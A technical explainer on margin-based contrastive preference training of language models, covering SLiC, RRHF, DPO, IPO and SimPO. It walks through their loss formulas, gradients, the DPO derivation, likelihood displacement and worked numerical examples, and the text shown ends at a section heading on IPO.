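# Margin-Based Contrastive Training of Language Models on High-Reward and Low-Reward Outputs

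## What is a language model taught when good and bad outputs are compared?

Margin-based contrastive training is a family of methods for adjusting a language model after its initial training on large amounts of text. Developers collect several outputs for the same prompt, score them, and change the model's parameters so that a high-scoring output becomes more probable relative to a low-scoring one. Many versions also set a margin, an amount by which the better output should lead. These methods grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) explains that "contrastive" means the loss, the number that training reduces, is computed by comparing examples rather than from each example alone.

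Papers in this field call a complete sampled output a response, a completion or a rollout. The word trajectory covers all of these, whether the output is a short answer, a long chain of reasoning or an agent's sequence of actions. In a training pair, the trajectory with the higher reward is called chosen and the other is called rejected.

### The probability of a trajectory

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far, and the software draws one of them. Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, accordingly write the probability of a whole output as a product:

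$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the trajectory, $y_t$ is its $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. $\pi$ stands for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for whatever selects the actions, and $\theta$ for the model's parameters.

Suppose the prompt is "What is 7 times 8?" and the correct answer is the three tokens "It", "is" and "56". If the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to "It" as the first token, 0.8 to "is" after "It", and 0.9 to "56" after "It is", the trajectory has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. The wrong answer "It is 54" has the same first two factors. If the model assigns a probability of 0.02 to "54" after "It is", the wrong trajectory has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.008.

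A product of many token probabilities quickly becomes very small. An answer of 500 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹, far below the smallest positive number that the common 32-bit format can store. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, which gives the same answer a log-likelihood of about −347, a number the format can easily store. For "It is 56" the sum is −0.69 − 0.22 − 0.11 = −1.02, and for "It is 54" it is −4.83. A logarithm increases with its argument, so the ranking of outputs does not change. The difference between two log-likelihoods is the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities. Here the difference is 3.81, the logarithm of 45, so the right answer is 45 times as probable as the wrong one.

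Each additional token adds a negative number (or at best zero) to a trajectory's log-likelihood, so long trajectories tend to have low log-likelihoods whatever their quality. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) therefore uses the average log-likelihood per token, which for "It is 56" is −0.34.

### Why imitating good outputs is not enough

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first step after initial training. Developers collect prompts with good outputs, written by people or other models, and adjust the model's parameters to raise the log-likelihood of those outputs. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a model for mathematics, gives a formula for the SFT gradient, the direction in which training moves the parameters. The formula averages the gradients of the log-probabilities of the tokens in the good output, and it includes no bad outputs.

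Training only on good outputs may not be enough, because it can also make bad outputs more likely. Probabilities sum to one across all possible outputs, so the probability that a good answer gains can come from irrelevant strings of text rather than from bad answers. Suppose that SFT on "It is 56" raises the probability of "It" from 0.5 to 0.9, "is" from 0.8 to 0.95 and "56" from 0.9 to 0.92, while "54" falls from 0.02 to 0.018. The probability of the right answer rises from 0.36 to 0.79. The probability of the wrong answer, "It is 54", also rises, from 0.008 to about 0.015, because it starts with the same two words.

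In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) found that training a model only on good answers can also make bad answers more likely. They fine-tuned OPT-350M, a language model with 350 million parameters, on only the chosen answers in HH-RLHF, a collection of paired dialogue answers. The log-likelihoods of the chosen and rejected answers rose together, and some rejected answers became more likely than their chosen counterparts. Hong and colleagues attributed this to the loss, which does not penalize rejected outputs. This was a pilot study on one small model, and some common rise is unsurprising because both answers in a pair reply to the same conversation. Still, the result is a clear counterexample to the idea that imitation alone will separate good outputs from bad ones.

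Selecting demonstrations more strictly does not change the loss formula. *Aryabhata* (2025) describes a model for the mathematics questions of the JEE, the entrance examination for Indian engineering colleges. Its developers sampled four chains of reasoning per question, kept only those that reached the known answer, and fine-tuned on them, starting with the questions that the model had answered correctly all four times. Rejection sampling like this makes the demonstrations cleaner, but the failed chains are not used in the loss. A contrastive method includes them as rejected trajectories.

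### Where rewards and pairs come from

Developers need a way to judge which trajectories are better. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes human labellers as the most reliable source of human preferences, though they are expensive and disagree with one another. It is cheaper to train a reward model, which outputs a numerical score, or to prompt a capable language model to act as judge. Some datasets instead use rules of thumb, for example that the forum answer with more upvotes is better, or that a large model writes better answers than a small one. These rules cost almost nothing to apply but produce noisy labels.

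In mathematics and programming, an automatic checker can also score outputs by comparing the final answer with a known solution or running the code against tests. Lambert treats training on such verifiable rewards as a separate and newer branch of the field. The checker's scores don't depend on personal preference or require a human labeller, but if it inspects only the final answer, it gives full credit to reasoning that reaches the right answer through an error.

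Scored outputs are easy to turn into pairs. Meng and colleagues sampled five responses to each prompt at a temperature of 0.8 (a setting that controls how random the sampling is), scored them with a ranking model called PairRM, and took the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. With a checker, any correct trajectory can be paired with any incorrect one for the same question, so two correct and two incorrect samples give four possible pairs. A question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong gives none. In the plain version of the method, a pair shows which trajectory scored higher but not by how much.

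### From comparisons to a reward model

Comparisons are verdicts, while reinforcement learning needs numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise contests from 1952. It assumes that every item $i$ has a hidden positive strength $p_i$ and that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

Writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$ and dividing numerator and denominator by $e^{r_i}$ gives

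$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. As Lambert points out, only the difference counts: adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged. A set of comparisons therefore determines how far apart two outputs lie on the scale but fixes no absolute level for either of them.

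To fit a reward model, developers take a language model, add a small layer that outputs one number, and minimize $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r))$ over the dataset, where $y_c$ is the chosen trajectory and $y_r$ is the rejected one. The loss is about 0.13 when the chosen trajectory scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and about 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. It approaches zero as the chosen trajectory's lead grows, but never reaches it.

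In reinforcement learning, the language model then generates outputs, the fitted reward model scores them, and an algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, OpenAI's early and much-copied recipe, used roughly 10,000 demonstrations for fine-tuning, then 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

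The pipeline is laborious, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that a poorly trained reward model can badly affect every step after it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which removes the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. Most margin-based methods build on this approach, but they have not replaced reinforcement learning. In Lambert's reading of the comparisons, DPO and its variants perform slightly worse than reinforcement learning, but developers keep using them because they are much simpler to run.

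### The reference model and KL divergence

A reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and a language model under enough pressure will find outputs that score well and read badly. RLHF guards against this with a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from which training starts, usually the product of SFT. The training objective pays for reward and charges for distance from that copy:

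$$\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ r(x, y) \right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, here over outputs sampled from the model in training, and a larger $\beta$ keeps that model closer to its starting point. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \right]$$

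The quantity in the brackets is the log-ratio of a trajectory, which is its log-likelihood under the trained model minus its log-likelihood under the reference model. A positive log-ratio means training has made the trajectory more probable. KL divergence is the average log-ratio over trajectories sampled from the trained model.

Drift is the movement of the trained model's output distribution away from the reference model's. Its usual measure is KL divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. If the trained model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37. The measure is not symmetric, and swapping the two models gives 0.51.

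### On-policy and offline data

In the kind of reinforcement learning described above, the current model generates the trajectories, and new ones replace them as the model changes. Such data are called on-policy. Offline data are a fixed set collected beforehand, perhaps from people or quite different models. Winata and colleagues also use "off-policy" for training that gathers new data as it goes but samples them from a model other than the one being trained.

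Much of the data used in practice is only partly on-policy. Meng and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt from the model they were about to train, so the data was close to on-policy at the first step. But they sampled only once, so the data became less on-policy as training changed the model. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Lambert reports that work on Tülu 3, an openly documented model from 2024, favoured including responses from the model being trained in the pairs. The later Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 projects took chosen responses from a model with 32 billion parameters and rejected ones from a model with 0.6 billion, on the theory that the contrast within a pair matters more than which model produced the responses.

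### Two quantities called "margin"

The literature uses "margin" for two different things. In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) use it to mean the chosen trajectory's log-likelihood minus the rejected one's, and they write that this margin increases during training. It is measured for each pair at each step and can be negative. "Likelihood gap" is a clearer name for this difference, and it also works when log-ratios are compared. In the multiplication example, the gap is 3.81.

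Meng and colleagues introduce a "target reward margin", written $\gamma$, which is a setting. They choose it before training, and the loss subtracts it from the difference between the two trajectories' rewards:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\left( r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r) - \gamma \right)$$

In SimPO the reward is the average log-likelihood per token multiplied by a constant $\beta$, so the difference inside the brackets is a scaled likelihood gap. The formula now gives the chosen trajectory better than even odds only if its reward leads by more than $\gamma$. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) shortens the name to "target margin". *On Negative-aware Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (2025) calls the fixed setting a "reward margin", a phrase that others use for the measured gap. The abstract of *SimPO* uses "margin" in both senses in one sentence, which describes a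 target margin that encourages "a larger margin".

Because "margin" can mean either the measured gap or a training setting, a report that the margin grew from 1 to 4 may describe a successful run or a change to its settings. A wide gap also doesn't imply that the chosen trajectory has become likely. If the probability of the right answer to the multiplication question fell from 0.36 to 0.036 and that of the wrong answer from 0.008 to 0.0008, the log-probability gap would still be 3.81. Yuan and colleagues recorded training runs in which the gap widened while both log-likelihoods fell. The fall in the chosen trajectory's log-likelihood is called likelihood displacement.

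## What form do the losses share?

Likelihood displacement is possible because most of these losses are simple functions of only the difference between the chosen trajectory's log-likelihood and the rejected one's. Two groups arrived at this form within about a year of each other. A group at Google designed a ranking loss to improve summaries and other short texts, and a group at Stanford derived a closely related loss from the RLHF objective.

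### Ranking losses on sampled outputs

Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, began with a weakness of SFT on tasks such as summarization. The training set usually contains one good output per input. A model trained on it learns to make that output likely but never learns which of two other outputs is better, so its likelihoods often rank its own outputs badly. The problem appears in beam search, which extends several probable partial outputs in parallel and returns the most probable complete one. Keeping more partial outputs leads to more probable complete ones, but beyond some number their quality falls.

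Their remedy, sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), adds a stage after SFT. The fine-tuned model generates several candidates for each input in its own training set. A similarity function scores each candidate by comparing the model's internal representation of it with that of the known good output. Training then continues on pairs of candidates, with the more similar one as the chosen trajectory, using this loss:

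$$\max\left(0,\; \delta - \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\right)$$

This is called a hinge loss because its graph is a straight slope that bends into a flat line. The constant $\delta$ is a target margin. If $\delta$ is 1 and the likelihood gap is 0.4, the loss is 0.6. Once the gap reaches 1, the loss is zero and the pair no longer affects training.

Zhao and colleagues compared this plain ranking loss with three others: one whose margin grows with the difference in similarity, one that ranks a whole list of candidates, and one that directly maximizes the expected similarity. They trained a model with about 500 million parameters on four summarization datasets and measured ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. All four losses improved the overall score relative to SFT by similar amounts, 4.27% for the plain ranking loss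 and 3.47% to 3.63% for the other three.

The next step was to replace similarity with human judgement. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, trained on pairs that reflect human preferences and used the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\left(0,\; \delta - \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\right) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{ref}} \mid x)$$

with $\delta$ set to 1. The second term is a regularizer, an addition that restrains training. It is the ordinary SFT loss on a target output $y_{\text{ref}}$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. It keeps the model near its starting point, as the KL penalty does in RLHF, but without a second copy of the model in memory. The target can be the human-written output from the SFT data or the best of the model's own samples, and the choice made little difference to the results.

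Zhao and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts. They sampled eight summaries per post from a 770-million-parameter model, and an 11-billion-parameter ranking model trained on human comparisons sorted them into pairs. The same ranking model ranked the SFT model's summaries above those written by the Reddit users 45% of the time. Further SFT on the best of the eight samples raised this to 65%, and SLiC-HF raised it to about 86%. The last two runs used the same kind of samples and the same ranking model, so this suggests that the rejected summaries contained useful information.

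The ranking model that labelled the training pairs was also used to score these results, which favours SLiC-HF, but human raters preferred its summaries too. On 100 posts, they picked the SLiC-HF summary as the best of four 73% of the time and the summary from further SFT 5% of the time. The SLiC-HF summaries were longer (about 38 words against 28), but their advantage remained among summaries of similar length. Training directly on human comparisons of other models' summaries was less stable. The loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer, so the researchers had to use the ranking model to pick a good intermediate checkpoint.

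*RRHF* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) presents a similar method that accepts any number of responses to a prompt from any source, including people and other models. It scores each response by its average log-likelihood per token, $p_i$, and sums $\max(0, p_i - p_j)$ over every pair in which response $i$ has the lower reward. The loss has no target margin, so a pair stops contributing once the higher-reward response scores higher by any amount. The researchers left out the margin because the results were good without it and choosing its size took time. They added an SFT loss on the highest-reward response, weighted equally with the ranking loss. In early trials, weighting the ranking loss 10 or 100 times more heavily made the results worse.

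RRHF needs one or two models during training, while PPO needs four. In a human comparison on the HH-RLHF dialogue data, annotators preferred RRHF's answer in 27 cases and PPO's in 25, and called 48 a tie. These early methods could therefore compete with reinforcement learning in the settings their developers tried, but neither loss was derived from the RLHF objective.

### From the RLHF objective to DPO

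*Direct Preference Optimization* supplied that connection. The derivation starts from the RLHF objective. For a single prompt, the reward and the KL penalty are both averages over the trained model's outputs, so they fit into one average:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum. The reward term can then move inside the logarithm, because $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $\exp(r/\beta)$:

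$$\min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\left(r(x,y)/\beta\right)} \right]$$

The denominator looks almost like a probability distribution, except that its values do not sum to one. Dividing it by its own sum over all possible outputs fixes this. That sum is the normalizing constant

$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\left(r(x,y)/\beta\right)$$

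and the rescaled distribution is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\left(r(x,y)/\beta\right)$$

In terms of $\pi^*$, the quantity to minimize is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The KL term is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, and $\log Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$. The best possible model is therefore $\pi^*$.

The formula for $\pi^*$ multiplies the reference model's probability for each output by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a prompt has two answers, each with reference probability 0.5, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With $\beta$ = 0.5, the factors are $e^2$ = 7.39 and $e^0$ = 1, so $Z$ is 4.19 and the best model gives the answers probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. With $\beta$ = 0.1, the first answer would have a probability above 0.9999.

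Nobody can compute $Z$ this way for a real language model, because the sum runs over every possible output. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ different outputs of only 20 tokens. The solution was known before DPO, but this constant was the obstacle to using it.

DPO avoids the constant by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

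The first term, $\beta$ times the log-ratio, is the implicit reward. In the example it is 0.28 for the first answer and −0.72 for the second. Adding $\beta \log Z$, which is 0.72, recovers the original rewards of 1 and 0.

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both trajectories answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and subtraction removes it:

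$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} \right)$$

This expresses the probability of a human verdict through two language models. The last step puts the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the unknown $\pi^*$ and looks for the parameters that make the recorded verdicts most probable. For one pair, the loss is

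$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} \right)$$

The direct preference optimization (DPO) loss is the reward-model loss of RLHF with implicit rewards in place of fitted ones. Computing it takes four log-likelihoods, two from the model being trained and two from the reference model. Developers can compute the reference model's two in advance because that model never changes. The default $\beta$ in the paper is 0.1, except for summarization, where it is 0.5.

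The substitution does not restrict which preferences the model can express. Adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to a reward does not change the Bradley–Terry probabilities, and *Direct Preference Optimization* proves that it does not change the optimal model either. Among rewards that differ only by such an amount, exactly one has the form $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, provided that the reference model gives every output positive probability. Recent work still relies on this property. For example, *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) includes a prompt-only offset in its implicit reward formula and drops the offset when taking differences.

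### How far the equivalence with RLHF goes

The derivation shows that DPO and RLHF have the same ideal solution under the Bradley–Terry model. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo et al., 2024) extends the result to other losses. Suppose a reward model minimizes some loss on reward differences, and a language model minimizes the same loss on differences of $\beta$ times the log-ratio. Then the language model is the one that RLHF would produce with that reward model. This applies to global minima, and real training usually stops before reaching one.

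*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) points out that the RLHF optimum need not make the chosen trajectory more likely than the rejected one. By the formula for $\pi^*$, the optimal log-likelihood gap (chosen minus rejected) equals the reference model's gap plus the reward difference divided by $\beta$. Suppose the reference model's gap is −10, so the rejected trajectory starts about 22,000 times as likely as the chosen one. If the chosen trajectory's reward is higher by only 0.3 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the optimal gap is −10 + 3 = −7, and the rejected trajectory is still about 1,100 times as likely. The DPO loss for this pair, however, keeps falling as the gap rises above −7, even after it passes zero.

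The two results are compatible because they assume different data. A reward difference of 0.3 means that judges prefer the chosen trajectory about 57% of the time. If many judges compared the same two trajectories, about 43% of the verdicts would go the other way, and those verdicts would put the minimum of the loss at a gap of exactly −7. If a dataset has only one verdict per pair, there are no opposing verdicts, so the loss on each pair has no minimum at any finite gap. How closely DPO follows RLHF in practice depends on other pairs, early stopping and the limits of the model, none of which appear in the derivation.

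### The general form

The ranking losses and DPO now look very similar. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, who are a different group from the developers of RRHF, write the whole family as one formula. With $s_c$ and $s_r$ for the log-likelihoods of the chosen and rejected trajectories under the trained model, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\left( m\left( h_w(s_c) - h_l(s_r) \right) + \Lambda(s_c) \right)$$

The subscripts $w$ and $l$ stand for winner and loser. The functions $h_w$ and $h_l$ rescale the two log-likelihoods before the subtraction, for example by multiplying them by $\beta$ or dividing them by the number of tokens. The function $m$ turns the difference into a score, and the minus sign in front turns the score into a loss. $\Lambda$ is an optional regularizer that depends only on the chosen trajectory.

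The table shows how four losses fit this form. Here, $a$ is the difference that goes into $m$, $n$ is the number of tokens in a trajectory, and $g_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's likelihood gap, which is constant for each pair.

| Method | Type of loss | $h_w(s)$ and $h_l(s)$ | $m(a)$ | Regularizer $\Lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLiC-HF | Hinge | $s$ | $\min(0,\, a - \delta)$ | $\lambda$ times the log-likelihood of $y_{\text{ref}}$ |
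| RRHF | Hinge without margin | $s/n$ | $\min(0,\, a)$ | Log-likelihood of the best response |
| DPO | Logistic | $\beta s$ | $\log \sigma(a - \beta g_{\text{ref}})$ | None |
| IPO | Squared | $s$ | $-\left(a - g_{\text{ref}} - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$ | None |

IPO (identity preference optimization) trains the gap toward a fixed value instead of rewarding every increase. Some entries differ from those in the table by Yuan, Zeng and colleagues. Their table omits the minus sign before IPO's squared term, and without that sign training would push the gap away from its target. It also omits the $\beta$ that multiplies DPO's reference gap. Finally, it applies SLiC-HF's regularizer to the chosen trajectory, whereas the original method applies it to $y_{\text{ref}}$, which may be a different text.

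DPO's reference model appears in the table only as a constant inside $m$. *AMaPO* (2025) makes this explicit by rewriting the general form with a separate margin $\gamma$. In DPO, $\gamma$ equals $\beta$ times the reference model's gap, so each pair has its own value. That value depends on the probabilities the reference model assigns to the two trajectories and doesn't measure how much better one of them is. SimPO replaces this margin with one constant for all pairs.

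Some apparent differences between methods are only differences of scale. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, write the hinge loss as $\max(0, 1 - \gamma a)$, where $\gamma$ now multiplies the gap. This equals $\gamma$ times $\max(0, 1/\gamma - a)$, so their multiplier sets a target margin of $1/\gamma$. Their default of 0.05 corresponds to a margin of 20, compared with 1 in SLiC-HF. They also tried the hinge loss on log-ratios, which adds a reference model that SLiC-HF does not use. Later papers, including *Cal-DPO* (2024), often present this log-ratio version as SLiC.

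Liu and colleagues describe DPO as logistic regression on preference data and SLiC as almost a support vector machine, a classic method that separates two classes by the widest possible margin. Tang and colleagues extend the comparison by treating each pair as a classification problem. The correct answer is that the chosen trajectory is better, and the likelihood gap is the model's prediction, which is right if the gap is positive and wrong if it is negative. The natural loss is the number of errors, but it changes in jumps and gives training no slope to follow, so statisticians replace it with smoother curves such as the logistic, hinge and squared losses. Any other curve that slopes downward at a gap of zero gives a new training method. Tang and colleagues list several that had not yet been used for language models, including the exponential loss from AdaBoost, an older classification algorithm.

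The choice of curve may matter less than one would expect from the number of named methods. Tang and colleagues trained models with different curves and found similar trade-offs between performance and distance from the reference model, although the best $\beta$ differed from curve to curve. After tuning $\beta$, they also found similar performance on a summarization task. When two methods are compared at the same $\beta$, one may therefore do worse only because that $\beta$ suits it poorly.

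Later papers use the shared form as a starting point. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) describes most preference methods as minimizing a loss of the difference between two scores, and *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) adds a constant offset to the template of Yuan, Zeng and colleagues. The template also covers methods that do not really use a margin. If $m$ leaves its input unchanged, the loss splits into one part for the chosen trajectory and one for the rejected, and each can have its own target. SPPO, which has a separate squared loss for each trajectory, fits the template this way. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) uses a narrower definition, a loss that depends only on the difference in log-likelihoods. DPO, IPO, and SLiC without its regularizer meet this definition.

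### The gradient of DPO

The gradient shows what one training step does to a pair. Let $z$ be the difference between the two implicit rewards, so that the DPO loss is $-\log \sigma(z)$. The slope of the logistic function is $\sigma(z)(1 - \sigma(z))$. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss with respect to $z$ is

$$-\frac{\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))}{\sigma(z)} = -(1 - \sigma(z)) = -\sigma(-z)$$

The parameters $\theta$ affect $z$ only through the trained model's two log-likelihoods, because the reference model is frozen. The gradient of $z$ is therefore $\beta$ times the difference between their gradients, and the result is

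$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-z) \left[ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) \right]$$

Training moves against this gradient, so the first term in the brackets pushes the chosen trajectory's log-likelihood up and the second pushes the rejected one's down. Both terms have the same weight, $\beta\,\sigma(-z)$, but their effects on the parameters can differ greatly in size and can overlap.

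The factor $\sigma(-z)$ is the probability of the wrong verdict under the implicit rewards. At the start of training the two models are the same, so $z$ is 0 and every pair has a weight of 0.5. A pair ranked wrongly by 2 points has a weight of 0.88, while a pair ranked correctly by 4.6 points has a weight of 0.01. Training thus concentrates on pairs that the model still gets wrong. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the log-ratios must differ by 46 to produce a lead of 4.6 points, so a pair's weight becomes this small only after the model has changed a lot.

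The reference model does not appear in the brackets, so it affects the size of each pair's push, through $z$, but not the direction. The same is true of the hinge and squared losses in the table, ignoring the regularizers. The hinge loss applies a constant push until the gap reaches the target margin and none afterwards. The squared loss applies a push proportional to the gap's distance from the target, and the push reverses if the gap overshoots.

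*Direct Preference Optimization* tests a baseline without the weight, unlikelihood training, which raises the chosen trajectory's log-likelihood and lowers the rejected one's with constant force. When asked to summarize a Reddit post, the resulting model wrote a few words and then repeated "when" dozens of times. The researchers attribute this to the unconstrained lowering of likelihoods. A log-likelihood can fall without limit, so training can always reduce an unweighted loss by making the rejected trajectory less likely, even when it is already practically impossible. DPO's weight shrinks the push as the gap grows, which slows this process but does not set a lower limit for either likelihood.

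### A worked pair

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen trajectory a log-likelihood of −40 and the rejected one −42. After some training with $\beta$ = 0.1, the model being trained gives them −45 and −60. The chosen trajectory's log-ratio is −45 − (−40) = −5, and the rejected one's is −60 − (−42) = −18. The gap between the log-ratios is −5 − (−18) = 13.

Multiplying by $\beta$ gives a difference of 1.3 between the implicit rewards, so the loss is $-\log \sigma(1.3)$, or 0.241. Before training, the difference was 0 and the loss was $-\log 0.5$, or 0.693. Judged by the loss, training has gone well, since the loss has fallen by almost two thirds and the probability of the correct verdict under the implicit rewards has risen from 0.5 to 0.79.

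But the chosen trajectory's log-likelihood fell by 5, so the model is now about 148 times less likely to produce it ($e^5 \approx 148$). The loss fell because the rejected trajectory's log-likelihood dropped by 18, which made it about 66 million times less likely ($e^{18} \approx 6.6 \times 10^7$).

Quite different results would have given the same loss:

| Trained log-likelihoods (chosen, rejected) | Chosen trajectory | Rejected trajectory | Log-ratio gap | Loss |
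|---|---|---|---|---|
| −45, −60 | 148 times less likely | 66 million times less likely | 13 | 0.241 |
| −40, −55 | Unchanged | 442,000 times less likely | 13 | 0.241 |
| −35, −50 | 148 times more likely | 3,000 times less likely | 13 | 0.241 |
| −22, −37 | 66 million times more likely | 148 times more likely | 13 | 0.241 |

Most developers would want the third result. In the last, training has made the rejected trajectory more likely, which could be a serious fault if that trajectory were a harmful answer. The DPO loss is the same in all four cases because it depends only on the difference between the two log-likelihoods, and adding the same number to both leaves that difference unchanged. The gradient is also the same. In each case, raising the chosen log-likelihood by a small amount lowers the loss by 0.0214 times that amount, and raising the rejected one by the same amount increases the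 loss by just as much.

The other losses respond differently to the size of the gap, but their contrastive terms don't depend on the level of the likelihoods either. SLiC-HF's hinge term uses the raw log-likelihoods, whose gap was 2 before training. With a target margin of 1, that term was already zero and would have contributed no gradient for this pair. IPO's target for the log-ratio gap is $1/(2\beta)$, or 5, so its loss would have risen from 25 at the start to 64 at a gap of 13, and training would now be narrowing the gap. Each of these terms has the same value in all four rows of the table. Only a term that depends on an absolute likelihood, such as SLiC-HF's regularizer, can distinguish the rows.

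This freedom is harmless for an ordinary reward model, because only the differences between its scores matter, but a language model's log-likelihoods also determine what it writes. The uniqueness proof in *Direct Preference Optimization* implies that, because probabilities must sum to one, the training data would determine the level of the log-likelihoods if it fixed the differences between all possible outputs for a prompt. A dataset with one pair per prompt fixes only one difference. In the example, the reference model gives the two trajectories a combined probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸. Nearly all the rest belongs to outputs that the loss on this pair never compares with either trajectory, and those outputs can gain whatever probability the chosen trajectory loses.

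## What does a target margin change?

A loss on the likelihood gap determines how wide the gap should become, but not what the absolute likelihoods should be. Some of these losses are smallest at a specific gap, while others keep falling as the gap widens, so a target margin has different effects in different losses.

### Where each loss stops pushing

The table follows one pair as its log-ratio gap grows. Each number is the push toward a wider gap, measured as the rate at which the loss falls as the gap grows. The hinge loss has a target margin of 5. The other two losses use $\beta = 0.1$, which gives IPO a target of 5 as well.

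| Log-ratio gap | Hinge | Squared (IPO) | Logistic (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.043 |
| 6 | 0 | −2 | 0.035 |
| 13 | 0 | −16 | 0.021 |
| 50 | 0 | −90 | 0.0007 |

The three losses have different scales, so only the signs and the trend within each column are meaningful. A negative number means the loss pulls the gap back toward the target. Under the hinge loss, the gap of a pair past the margin can still change, because updates for other pairs alter the same parameters. If the gap falls below 5, the push returns. Only the logistic loss always pushes the gap wider, although the push becomes very weak as the gap grows.

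A simplified calculation shows how weak the push to widen the gap becomes. Let $z$ be the scaled gap, which is $\beta$ times the log-ratio gap, and suppose it grows at a rate equal to the pair's weight, $\sigma(-z)$. Starting from zero, it takes $z + e^z - 1$ units of time to reach $z$. That is 103 units for a scaled gap of 4.6 and about 9,900 for 9.2. Real training is more complicated, but the final gap in a DPO run also depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, because no finite gap minimizes the loss.

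### The argument for IPO

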